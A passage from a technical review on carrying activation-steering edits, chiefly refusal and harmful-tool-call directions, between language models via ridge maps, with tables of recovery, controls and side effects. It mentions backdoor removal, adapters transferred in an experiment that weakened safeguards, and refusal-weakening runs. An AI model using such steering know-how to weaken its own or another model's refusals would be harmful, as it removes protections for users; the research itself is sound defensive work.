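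For a worked example, let the penalty λ be 9, and let the fitting activations have sums of squares of 900 and 1 along two axes. The edit uses the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The two factors are 900/909 ≈ 0.99 and 1/10 = 0.1, so

Sr ≈ (0.594, 0.080) and c ≈ 0.60.

Even if the target is an exact copy of the source (A = I), the carried direction is about 45 degrees off. Once rescaled to length one, it pushes at full strength, almost entirely along the first axis.

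Now add prompts that contribute 90 to the sum of squares along the second axis. The second factor rises to 91/100, so

Sr ≈ (0.594, 0.728) and c ≈ 0.94,

and the carried direction is only about 2 degrees off. This doesn't take many prompts. Suppose 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts lie on either side of the overall average, 3.35 apart along the second axis. Each contributes (3.35/2)² ≈ 2.8, which makes 90 in total. Contrasting prompts add variance exactly where the edit needs it, which is probably why so few were enough for refusal.

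At a fixed penalty, adding texts never increases the quantity

λ rᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹r,

whose square root, times ‖A‖, is an upper limit on the length of the error. It falls from 0.58 to 0.06 in the example. In practice the experimenter chooses the penalty again for each set of texts, so the guarantee is only approximate.

A smaller penalty also raises coverage, which can be misleading. In the example, reducing λ from 9 to 0.01 raises coverage from 0.60 to 0.99 without any new data. But the data still have a sum of squares of only 1 along the second axis, so chance correlations can dominate the map's behaviour there. The proposition doesn't reflect this because it averages over the noise. Armstrong and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the penalty according to how well the map predicted left-out texts.

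High coverage also can't make up for a target that represents the concept differently. In the two-feature example used earlier for CKA, the source's safety feature has a variance of 1. With 10,000 texts and a penalty of 9, its coverage is 10,000/10,009, or 0.999. But the target lacks the feature, so Ar is zero, κ is infinite and there is no edit to transfer.

The carried direction can also be wrong in a less extreme case. With the original sums of squares of 900 and 1, the direction (0.96, 0.28) has a coverage of 0.95. If A stretches the second axis ten times as much as the first, the native direction is (0.96, 2.8) and the carried direction is about (0.95, 0.28), which is 55 degrees away.

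### How well coverage predicts recovery

The score needs no labels from the target and uses the target's activations only to choose the penalty. The table shows the average score for five of the maps.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science questions | Truthfulness questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic only | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| General | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
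| General, plus a few of the tool's kind | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| General, plus all of the tool's kind | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Across more than 16,000 runs, including every pair, map and random draw, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for science questions, 0.68 for truthfulness questions and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, there seemed to be a coverage threshold. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and 94% of them recovered at least 80%. Runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%.

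The threshold is less general than it looks. The general map averages 0.88, so most of the refusal runs below 0.8 probably used the arithmetic map, and the contrast is largely between one very unsuitable set of texts and several better ones. The value of 0.95 is also specific to refusal. On truthfulness questions, the general map recovered 77% with a coverage of only 0.64, more than it recovered for refusal with 0.88. Anyone transferring a different edit would need to find out how much coverage it needs.

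Coverage also doesn't predict which pairs of models will work. With the general map, the correlation between coverage and refusal recovery across the 100 pairs was −0.05, although average recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. This is partly because coverage depends on the source, the texts and the penalty, so it is nearly the same for every target with a given source. The formula represents differences between targets with κ, which the coverage score leaves out. The exception was the correctness direction on science questions with all the added prompts, where the correlation was 0.71. In that case, larger source models had both higher coverage and higher recovery.

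R² predicts recovery about as well as coverage does when measured on the prompts that define the tool. Its correlation with recovery was 0.74 for refusal, 0.67 for both kinds of question and 0.41 for sentiment. Measuring R² this way requires running the target model on those prompts, but it still doesn't require labels.

Sadeghi and Becker built their maps from neutral text alone, and their results fit the same pattern. For truthfulness, the maps had an average R² of 0.18 on the concept's own texts, and the transferred steering directions had, on average, 58% of the native effect. For sentiment, the averages were 0.32 and 75%. This is weak evidence because it covers only two concepts.

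### Choosing a source model

Armstrong and colleagues compared source models using the KL divergence from their activation-replacement test. Unlike coverage, this divergence depends on both models in a pair. They ran the test on held-out general prompts and compared the results with refusal recovery under the general map.

Across all pairs, the rank correlation was only −0.35 (interval −0.72 to 0.05), because some targets react more strongly than others to any replacement. Subtracting each target's average strengthened it to −0.46. The measure worked better for the correctness direction, with correlations across all pairs of −0.64 on science questions and −0.53 on truthfulness questions.

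Choosing the source with the lowest divergence for each target raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. The best choice in hindsight would have given 80%, so choosing by divergence achieved half of the possible gain. A stronger relationship between divergence and recovery would be surprising, since general prompts hardly test the refusal direction. Sixteen prompts of each kind help far more than choosing the right source, so this ranking is mainly useful when no suitable prompts are available.

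### Carrying an edit or rebuilding it

The prompts that improve the map could also be used to build the tool directly in the target. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two options, using the same prompts for both. To build the tool without labels, they took the direction along which the target's activations on those prompts vary most. They still had to choose which way the direction points, and for refusal they used the two categories of prompt to decide. The sentiment rows again give the gap, in points, to the target's own probe.

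| Tool | Prompts | Carried | Rebuilt without labels | Rebuilt with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Refusal | 256 of each kind | 102% | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions | 10 | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| Science questions | 200 | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| Truthfulness questions | 10 | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| Truthfulness questions | 200 | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment | 10 | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
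| Sentiment | 256 | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

Carrying helps most when the concept is hard to find without labels. On science questions, the direction found without labels did worse than the model's ordinary ranking of the answers, while the carried one recovered 88%. With only 10 reviews, the carried sentiment probe beat one built from the same reviews with labels, because its source probe had used 100. Among safety edits, carrying would help most with a behaviour that takes a lot of work to label but whose typical prompts are easy to collect. Armstrong and colleagues steered only with the refusal direction, so they didn't test whether carrying saves labels for a steering edit.

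For refusal, the comparison also makes the 102% recovery weaker evidence for the map. The main direction of variation in a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts is already close to the target's refusal direction. A map fitted on such prompts can learn to turn the source's contrast between the two groups into the target's. The connector in the stitching section did this when it stored only two typical activations, "refuse" and "comply". High recovery then shows that both models separate the same prompts, but not that the map is accurate for anything else.

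Armstrong and colleagues sent their random source directions only through the general map. Sending them through the map fitted with the added instructions would help to tell these possibilities apart, because it would show whether that map turns almost anything into a refusal direction. It is unlikely to do so as much as the two-activation connector, because the general questions give it many other directions to fit. This is a greater concern for the map fitted only on harmful and harmless instructions.

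The 54% from the general map is better evidence that the models share something, because its fitting texts came from ordinary question sets. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, provide further evidence of this kind. They studied models that can call software tools and fitted maps from smaller to larger models using only harmless requests. They then carried over a direction associated with harmful tool calls and steered the larger models away from it. The share of responses with a harmful call fell by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 8 in Ministral-3-14B. Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points. (The study also tested steering that made harmful calls more common.)

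The size of the Llama result is uncertain because the drop ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the responses. But the effect shows that the texts used to fit the map don't have to include harmful requests. Harmless requests for tool use have the same format as the prompts the edit acts on, and their activations may vary enough along the edit's direction to cover it. Bonás and colleagues don't report coverage, so this explanation is untested.

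### The conflict with Syed's results

The refusal directions easily beat their controls, whereas all six effective transfers in Syed's insecure-code study failed at least one control. Both studies used ridge regression. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because three of Syed's four base models are also in the November study. The two smallest of these, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, had recoveries of at least 97% when refusal directions were transferred to them. The studies also differ in many other ways.

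| | Refusal, Armstrong and colleagues | Insecure code, Syed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Halfway up, or three quarters in one model | Last |
| Fitting texts | 5,400 questions plus 32 to 512 instructions | 115 prompts |
| Ridge penalty | Chosen by prediction error | Fixed at 1 |
| What the direction compares | Two kinds of prompt in one model | Two versions of a model on the same prompts |
| Length of the carried vector | Matched to the native one | Set by the map |
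| Where the edit acts | Every token | Last token of the prompt |
| Sign of success | Refusals appear | Code disappears |
| Origin of the behaviour | The developers' own training | One pass over about 6,000 examples |

Any of these could contribute, and what follows is conjecture. It probably matters whether success means stopping a behavior or producing one, since a random disturbance can easily stop a model from writing code but will rarely make it write a refusal. For this to contribute, the carried vectors would also have to be too long, because random directions of the native length did almost nothing in three of Syed's models. The layer may matter too, since the average R² within a domain in the November study fell from 0.47 at the middle layer to 0.34 at the last.

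A gap in the maps' training data is another possible explanation. Training on insecure code probably shifts a model's activations in a similar way on almost every prompt, and Syed's direction is the average of that shift, so activations from just one version of the model may vary little along it. If the maps were fitted on one version of each model, their training data would have contained little information about this direction, even though the same 115 prompts were used to define it. Fitting on both versions would fix that, but the map could then learn just to turn one model's shift into the other's. Testing for this would require passing random source directions through the same map as a control.

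A first step, requiring relatively little work, would be to calculate the coverage of Syed's directions from the activations that the maps already use. A decisive experiment would then use the three shared models to transfer both the refusal direction and the insecure-code direction under both set-ups, with vectors of equal length and many random controls. If the insecure-code direction beats its controls in the refusal set-up, Syed's negative result was due to the method, and changing one feature of the set-up at a time would show which one was responsible. If it still fails there, while refusal passes even with a map fitted on 115 prompts at the last layer, the two behaviours differ in how well they transfer.

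## What published transfers of safety edits checked and found

Other published transfers used different models, maps and edits, so they can help explain why Syed's results differed so much from those of Armstrong and colleagues. Researchers reported success for most of these transfers, but how strongly a success supports the map depends on what they compared it with.

### Backdoors and trained adapters

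In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models, using the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The vectors were for two established safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). They report that the transferred vectors changed outputs predictably and that small models can help align larger ones.

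They also designed a harder task, called corrupted capabilities, in which fine-tuning gives a model useful knowledge tied to a backdoor and the edit has to separate the two. A crude edit may well stop the bad behaviour, but it would probably destroy the knowledge too. Stopping the behaviour while keeping the knowledge is therefore better evidence than a drop in bad behaviour alone.

Oozeer and colleagues also propose using an autoencoder map between a base model and its fine-tuned version to switch between the two models' behaviours. Because the map itself is the edit, an error in it can affect anything the model does, rather than just one transferred direction. In a forum post about the work, they therefore ask whether a behaviour can move between models "while preserving language modeling".

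An adapter is a small trained module that changes a model's activations, and the change can depend on the activation it receives. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Command-V*, copy the effect of an adapter from a donor model to a recipient with a different architecture. If the adapter adds Δ(x) to the donor's activation x, the edit in the recipient has the form

h′ = h + MΔ(Nh + c),

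where N and M are linear converters between corresponding layers. The researchers derive the converters from both models' activations on a small set of prompts, without any gradient training. For strengthening refusal, they report that the copied adapter matches direct fine-tuning with orders of magnitude less compute. Fine-tuning is the native edit here, so recovery is high, but this comparison doesn't test specificity.

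The reverse converter N matters more for adapters than for ordinary steering. Steering with a refusal direction changes activations by the same amount on every prompt, whereas an adapter can change them on harmful prompts only, provided that N preserves the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If the few prompts used to fit N hardly vary in harmfulness, the adapter receives almost the same input for both kinds. Sudakov and colleagues re-tested the method on other model pairs, in an experiment that weakened safeguards. Transfers from a small Llama worked well into larger Llamas and unevenly into Qwen models.

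### A safety direction for image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a safety direction from language models to image generators. They applied the edit in the generators' text encoders, which turn the prompt into activations. The map therefore connects two models that process text, so the transfer is less surprising than it sounds.

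The source direction is the average difference across 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe image descriptions. One pair contrasts a man lying still on a pavement with a bloodied corpse in the same place. Poppi and colleagues fitted three kinds of map (a rotation, ridge regression and a small neural network) on 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and photo captions. They then generated images from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content and counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. The table shows the share of unsafe images with Llama-3.1-8B as the source.

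| Generator | No edit | Native | Carried, ridge | Carried, rotation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

With ridge regression, recovery is 85% to 96%. In the two Flux models, the random vector has almost no effect, so the result looks specific. But the random vector's recovery is 73% in Qwen-Image and 62% in Z-Image-Turbo, so both transfers would fail Syed's half-effect rule for controls.

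The image quality results partly favour the carried direction over a random vector. Poppi and colleagues measured quality with FID, a distance between the generated images and a reference set, where lower is better. In Qwen-Image, the random vector raised FID from 31.5 to 42.1, while the direction carried by the ridge map raised it only to 33.9 and removed more unsafe content. In Z-Image-Turbo, the two were closer, at 45.8 for the random vector and 42.2 for the carried direction. A fairer test would use many random vectors, each weakened until it damaged image quality only as much as the carried direction did.

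Image quality also matters when judging the rotation, whose results look better than the native direction's. In Z-Image-Turbo, the rotation nearly eliminated unsafe images, but FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5 and the images matched their captions less well. A detector won't flag an image that is too distorted to show anything. But in Flux1-Schnell, the rotation beat the native direction with no extra loss of quality. Vector length can't explain the rotation's advantage over ridge regression, because the researchers rescaled all vectors transferred from the same source to the same length.

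They also tried a baseline that needs neither a source model nor a map. They listed the six categories of unsafe content in a single text and used the target encoder's activation for that text as the steering vector. This reduced the share of unsafe images to 14.9% in Flux1-Schnell and 17.9% in Flux1-Dev, but it didn't work in Qwen-Image and hardly worked in Z-Image-Turbo. So in the Flux models, a good part of the benefit was available without any transfer.

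The same directions reduced unsafe content in Wan2.2, a video generator. The reported drop from about 75% to 7% overstates the improvement, because the 75% comes from a run that applied the directions in reverse, not from the unmodified generator.

### Fewer harmful tool calls

Models that use tools can refuse a request in words and still make the harmful call. Bonás and colleagues therefore counted harmful calls instead of refusals. They had 35 scenarios for building the direction, each in five languages, and sampled four responses to every version. If z is the share of those responses with a harmful call, z̄ its average and A the activation at the prompt's last token, their direction is the average of

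(z − z̄)A

within each language, summed over languages and rescaled to length one. If z were always 0 or 1, with a share p of the prompts at 1, this average would be p(1 − p) times the ordinary difference of means. The formula extends the difference of means to prompts on which the model behaves inconsistently.

Subtracting the carried direction reduced harmful calls from 48.4% to 13.0% of responses in Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.6% to 10.9% in Ministral-3-14B. A third pair, from Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.5-27B, couldn't test the safety edit because the larger model made harmful calls in only 1% of responses before the edit. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful calls after subtracting directions of equal length at the same layer.

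| Direction | Llama-3.1-70B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Carried | −35.2 | −7.7 |
| Native | −29.9 | −10.5 |
| Tendency to call any tool | −28.4 | −10.3 |
| Native method with shuffled labels | −17.6 | +6.8 |
| Probe for harmful calls | −14.8 | −3.1 |
| Three random directions | −1.0 to +0.8 | −0.5 to +1.6 |

The shuffled-label direction is a harder control than the random ones, for the same reason as the sign-randomised directions described earlier. In Llama, it has half the effect of the carried direction. Bonás and colleagues used only one shuffle per model, so it is hard to tell how typical that result is.

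The direction for calling any tool works nearly as well as the transferred one in Llama and better in Ministral, so the transferred edit may work partly by making the model less likely to call tools. But the edit left accuracy on 914 legitimate tool-use tasks unchanged in Llama and lowered it by only 0.8 points in Ministral. The researchers also built the tool-calling direction from harmful requests alone, where calling a tool often means complying, so the two directions may represent much the same thing.

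Recovery depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses the strength. At equal strength, it is 118% in Llama and 73% in Ministral. When Bonás and colleagues instead used development scenarios to choose a separate strength for each direction, the strength for Ministral's native direction was much lower. The native direction then reduced harmful calls by only 2.8 points, and recovery in Ministral rose to 277%, even though the carried direction and its effect were the same in both calculations.

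In these results, one edit transferred well despite low coverage. The map keeps only 256 principal components of the source activations, which contain 59% of the squared length of Ministral's direction and 42% of Llama's. Coverage therefore can't exceed √0.59 ≈ 0.77 for Ministral or √0.42 ≈ 0.65 for Llama. In the refusal experiments, runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4% on average, but here the pair with the 0.65 limit did at least as well as the native direction. It is therefore unlikely that the map worked because the harmless requests used to fit it covered the whole edit. Much of the discarded part may have been noise, since the direction comes from only 35 scenarios, and removing noise lowers coverage without harming the edit.

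In Llama, the edit acted at the second-to-last of 80 layers, nearly as late as Syed's. So an edit at a late layer can still have a specific effect, at least when it acts on every token.

An important control is missing because the random directions went straight into the larger model instead of through the map. The test set has only 40 scenarios, in 19 groups of related requests, and language models judged all the responses. Bonás and colleagues also tested edits in an environment where the tools really ran, but only in the smaller source models. In that environment, Llama-3.1-8B's native direction reduced harmful outcomes from 59.5% to 41.8% of tasks. No one has checked whether the carried direction also reduces harmful outcomes in the 70-billion-parameter model when the tools really run.

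### Shorter reasoning in much larger models

The largest target so far has 235 billion parameters, although the edit isn't a safety edit. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) builds a steering direction that makes a reasoning model double-check itself less often. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko trained this pair on Qwen3-1.7B and chose 35 points, all in one solution, where the model was about to express doubt. In the description of each point's activation, Vitenko replaced the predicted next step with a plain continuation of the solution. The steering direction is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions.

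Vitenko used ridge maps to transfer the edit to three larger Qwen3 models, fitting the maps on about 46,700 positions per model pair. These positions came from web documents and both models' reasoning, and included many of the paragraph breaks where the edit acts. The table shows results on 400 mathematics questions.

| | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved, carried direction | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
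| Tokens saved, random source direction through the map | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5% |
| Tokens saved, native difference of means | 26.7% | 25.9% | not tested |
| Change in accuracy, carried direction | −0.1 points | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |

Sending random source directions through the map made the answers longer, so this map doesn't turn arbitrary directions into the desired edit. Bonás and colleagues lacked this control. The random result for the 235B model comes from development questions.

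The savings are close to the source model's 30.2%, partly because Vitenko chose strengths to match it. For each larger model, Vitenko considered only strengths that reduced accuracy slightly, and used the one whose saving on development questions was closest to the source's. Accuracy gives a more independent comparison. On competition problems, it fell by 3 to 6 points in the larger models and by 7 in the source.

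Building this direction natively would require an autoencoder trained on the larger model. Vitenko instead mapped the larger model's activations to the small model, read them with the small model's autoencoder, edited the descriptions and mapped the result back. The new direction had a cosine of about 0.95 with the carried one, but both passed through the same forward map, so they would share its errors. The difference-of-means direction allows a cleaner comparison because Vitenko built it separately in the small model and in the 8B model. The carried version saved 22.0% of tokens and the native one 26.7%, so the carried version recovered 82% of the native saving.

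Vitenko also tested whether the small model's autoencoder could read the larger models' activations, and it succeeded only partly. After translation into words and back, the rebuilt activations explained 33% of the variance in the 8B model and 39% in the 30B model, compared with 63% in the small model. The two maps alone, without the translation into words, preserved 58% and 69% of the variance, respectively.

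In a simpler comparison, Vitenko gave the autoencoder the small model's own activation on the same text and mapped only the result to the larger model. This explained 32% and 37% of the variance, almost as much as starting from the larger model's activation. The descriptions mostly captured the text both models had read and little about how the larger model differed. The difference between the two models' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.19 with the difference in how likely the models were to express doubt next.

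This can be reconciled with the finding that probes carry over better than steering directions, because a probe needs only one number from the activation, while a description has to capture far more. When Vitenko measured how far the mapped activations extended along the steering direction instead of using descriptions, the correlation was higher, at 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model.

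### Weak and negative results

A transfer experiment can fail even if the map is good. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, summarises the results of Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026), which covers 20 ordered pairs drawn from five models. Carried directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The carried directions' advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14).

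The native directions barely worked, so recovery is meaningless here, as it was for French in the larger Gemma 2. The experiment therefore can't show whether the maps worked.

Pinto's experiments show why testing at a single strength isn't enough, even if the native effect there is strong. Pinto compared the same steering direction in ordinary chat and in an agent that uses tools, and divided its effect in the agent by its effect in chat. Depending on the strength, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.84 to 10.05 in one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B. Pinto moved directions between settings rather than between models, but recovery is the same kind of ratio. For example, if a carried direction needs 1.5 times the strength of the native one, recovery is near zero at a strength where only the native direction works, and near 100% at a higher strength where both work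 fully.

Transfers between reasoning models and ordinary ones have gone badly even when the architecture is the same. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) took directions for behaviours such as checking an answer or changing strategy from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and tested them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model with the same width and depth. Correlations were near zero for every behaviour except breaking a problem into subgoals, which had a weak correlation of 0.16. Steering along a direction for problem difficulty also did not produce effects that grew with steering strength, so there was no clear native effect for a transferred edit to reproduce.

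Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found something similar with cognitive biases such as neglecting base rates. A direction that controlled an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning-trained sibling under the same procedure. But *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors for reasoning, extracted from one model, improved two others in the same architecture family without being rebuilt. Much may depend on whether the receiving model already has the behaviour, because even a perfect map can't transfer a direction for double-checking to a model that never double-checks.

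### What separates successes from failures

Maps tend to work better between models of the same family, probably because related models tend to share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In the image study, ridge maps from Qwen3.5-9B had recoveries of 105% and 95% in the two generators whose text encoders are also Qwen models, but 71% and 66% in the two Flux models, which use a different encoder. The differences were much smaller when the source was Llama or Mistral. But family isn't decisive. The maps that Chen and colleagues fitted between two Gemma 2 models failed to transfer Czech, and most of the 110 pairs in the refusal study combine models from different families.

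The texts used to fit the map seem to matter more. The clearest successes came from maps fitted on texts in the same format as the prompts on which the edit acts: photo captions for image descriptions, harmless tool requests for harmful ones, and reasoning traces for a reasoning edit. But each of these studies used only one set of fitting texts, so only the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues isolate the effect of the texts.

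A failed transfer is informative about the map only if the native edit works. The native edit worked for Czech, but it hardly worked in Agarwal's comparison or in the steering tests by Gjølbye and colleagues.

Controls matter most when a transfer appears to succeed. If Poppi and colleagues had left out the random vector, the results for all four generators would have looked equally convincing. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) covers several of these points. It compares a refusal direction transferred to an unseen Mistral model with native and random directions at a range of strengths. It also tests the direction on prompts from outside the original data, including prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests.

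| Study | Models and map | Result | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma; learned maps, including autoencoders | Carried vectors remove backdoors and change refusal | Retention of useful knowledge | A switch that maps whole activations can affect other behaviour |
| Wang and colleagues | Different architectures; linear converters from a small prompt set | Refusal adapter matches fine-tuning | Direct fine-tuning | Uneven results across families in a later test |
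| Poppi and colleagues | Language models to image generators; 27,000 harmless texts | 85% to 96% recovery (ridge, from Llama) | Native, random and text-based vectors | Random vector has a large effect in two of four generators |
| Bonás and colleagues | Same family, up to 70B; 1,024 harmless tool requests | Harmful calls down 35 and 8 points | Native, random, shuffled-label and related directions | No random source directions through the map |
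| Vitenko | Same family, up to 235B; web text and reasoning | 30% to 35% of tokens saved | Random source directions through the map | Strength chosen to match the source's saving |
| Agarwal | 20 ordered pairs of five models | Win rate of 71.0% | Native (68.0%) and baseline (65.7%) | Native directions barely work |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Reasoning model to ordinary model of the same size | Correlations near zero, at most 0.16 | Six kinds of reasoning behaviour | No clear native steering effect |

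## Side effects and failures that ordinary tests miss

A transferred edit can reproduce the full native effect and still be unsafe, because recovery measures only the behaviour that the edit targets. Some published studies also tested other behaviour, as Bonás and colleagues did with legitimate tool-use tasks. How much these checks reveal depends on the test and the strength of the edit.

### Measuring damage

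The easiest measure to compute is the average KL divergence on neutral text, which requires no labels but doesn't show which behaviour changed. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of steering's effects on nine kinds of safety-related behaviour. By default, it discards any setting with an average divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Even so, directions meant to reduce hallucination also changed the models' political answers, with shifts ranging from 25% rightward to 28% leftward.

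Capability tests can also miss damage. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and first measured the side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. They had steered only the last token, and the model answered each question in a single step, so the edit was applied only once per question. When they steered every position, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to school mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning and the edit is applied to each new token.

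The most obvious side effect of a refusal edit is that the model refuses harmless requests. Siu and colleagues left refusal-strengthening directions out of their benchmark because earlier work had found that these directions make models refuse everything. A deployed edit needs separate scores for harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer and for harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous.

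One way to reduce side effects is to steer only when a probe flags the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a direction that makes the model say "I don't know". In Llama, steering every question turned 7% of correct answers into abstentions. Steering only flagged questions turned 2% into abstentions and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. If the probe and the direction both come from another model, the map for each has to work.

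### Comparing edits at equal side effect

Suppose the target model refuses none of the test prompts without an edit, and 60% of them with either its native direction or the one carried over from another model. Recovery is then 100%, because the carried direction increases refusals as much as the native one does. But if the KL divergence from the unedited model on neutral text is 0.02 with the native direction and 0.08 with the carried one, the carried edit disturbs the model's output on that text much more.

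Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by comparing all directions at the same side effect,

K = (1/|N|) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x)) = κ₀,

where the sum runs over a set N of 200 neutral sentences x, and p₀ and p_T are the next-token probabilities without and with the edit. The budget κ₀ is the side effect of the target's own difference-of-means direction at a fixed strength.

They run each direction at six strengths and interpolate between the two whose side effects, K, lie on either side of the budget κ₀. The interpolation is linear in √K because, for small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength. Suppose a direction produces 20% refusals at K = 0.01 and 40% at K = 0.04. If κ₀ is 0.0225, its square root is 0.15, halfway between 0.1 and 0.2, so the estimated refusal rate is 30%.

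In the opening example, reducing the carried edit's K from 0.08 to 0.02 requires halving its strength. If refusals grow in proportion to strength, the edit then produces 30% refusals, and recovery falls from 100% to 50%.

The budget also makes comparisons with random directions fairer. At equal K, each model's own "I don't know" direction raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, respectively. But K doesn't measure how many correct answers were lost, because the neutral sentences contain no questions that the model had answered correctly.

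Bhandari and Wade turn the comparison round and measure damage at equal effect. Their cost is

accuracy(0) − accuracy(α*),

where α* is the strength at which the edit reaches a chosen share of its largest effect. This version suits a safety edit that has to meet a fixed standard, such as refusing 95% of harmful prompts.

### Why strength has to be set in the target

A coefficient tuned in the source model is a poor guide to the right coefficient in the target model because their activations differ so much in size. The table shows the typical activation length at the layer Bhandari and Wade steered, and the range of strengths at which steering along a direction for answer length caused few failed answers. The last column is the upper end of that range divided by the activation length.

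| Model | Activation length | Usable strengths | Upper end, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 50% |

A strength of 40 is usable in Qwen, but in Llama it would be more than four times the length of a typical activation. The highest usable strengths differ 50-fold between models. Dividing by activation length reduces this to about 6-fold, so calibration is still necessary. Pinto found a similar pattern for refusal directions, where the strength needed for half the full effect varied 479-fold across models, and 22-fold after dividing by activation length.

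Matching K accounts for the target's sensitivity and needs only unlabelled text, so it is a good way to find a starting strength. Choosing the final strength requires prompts that test the behaviour itself. Bonás and colleagues allowed only strengths that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks by at most 5 points on development data. From these, they chose the weakest strength whose benefit was within one standard error of the best.

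The edit's strength should then stay fixed. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses it once on separate data and uses it for every later test of control, general ability and robustness. In Llama-2-7B, a direction against hallucination raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78. When the prompt also gave the model a role to play, the score with the edit was only 0.67. Retuning the strength for each kind of prompt could have hidden this drop, but we can't count on such tuning in deployment.

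### What a dose-response curve reveals

A dose-response curve plots the effect of an edit against its strength. When Bhandari and Wade steered Qwen towards longer answers, the median length rose smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength increased from 0 to 40. At higher strengths, answers ran on towards the 2,048-token limit, and then generation broke down. But when they steered towards shorter answers, the four models' answers became at most 12% to 30% shorter before the output abruptly became empty.

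An edit tested at only one strength, just below such a collapse, would appear to work and show no sign of danger. This matters for transferred edits because a slightly different direction may cause a collapse at a different strength.

Broken answers can also look like success, because an empty answer is very short and contains nothing harmful, even when the request was harmful. Bhandari and Wade's original rule for choosing strengths treated this collapse as the largest possible effect. Where at least 30% of answers failed near the chosen strength, the measured loss in mathematics accuracy averaged 53 points, compared with 8 where fewer than 5% failed. They now exclude strengths with more than 10% failures and report the failure rate separately.

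The curve also helps diagnose why a carried edit is weak. If the carried edit's curve has the same shape as the native edit's but lies further to the right, the carried edit needs more strength. If it levels off lower, more strength won't help, and the map may have lost part of the direction.

### From short chats to agents

Most steering experiments use single questions and answers, while an agent works through long prompts, tool descriptions and several turns. Pinto measured full curves in both settings, with about 200 test items per model and a simulated set of tools. The table shows the strength at which directions for strengthening refusal reached half their full effect. (The study also weakened refusal.)

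| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

The directions still worked in the agent, and the fitted curves levelled off at almost the same height as in chat, but the strength needed changed. A strength that only just works in chat may be too weak for the Llama agent and needlessly strong for the larger Qwen and Gemma agents. The increase in required strength for Llama is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths.

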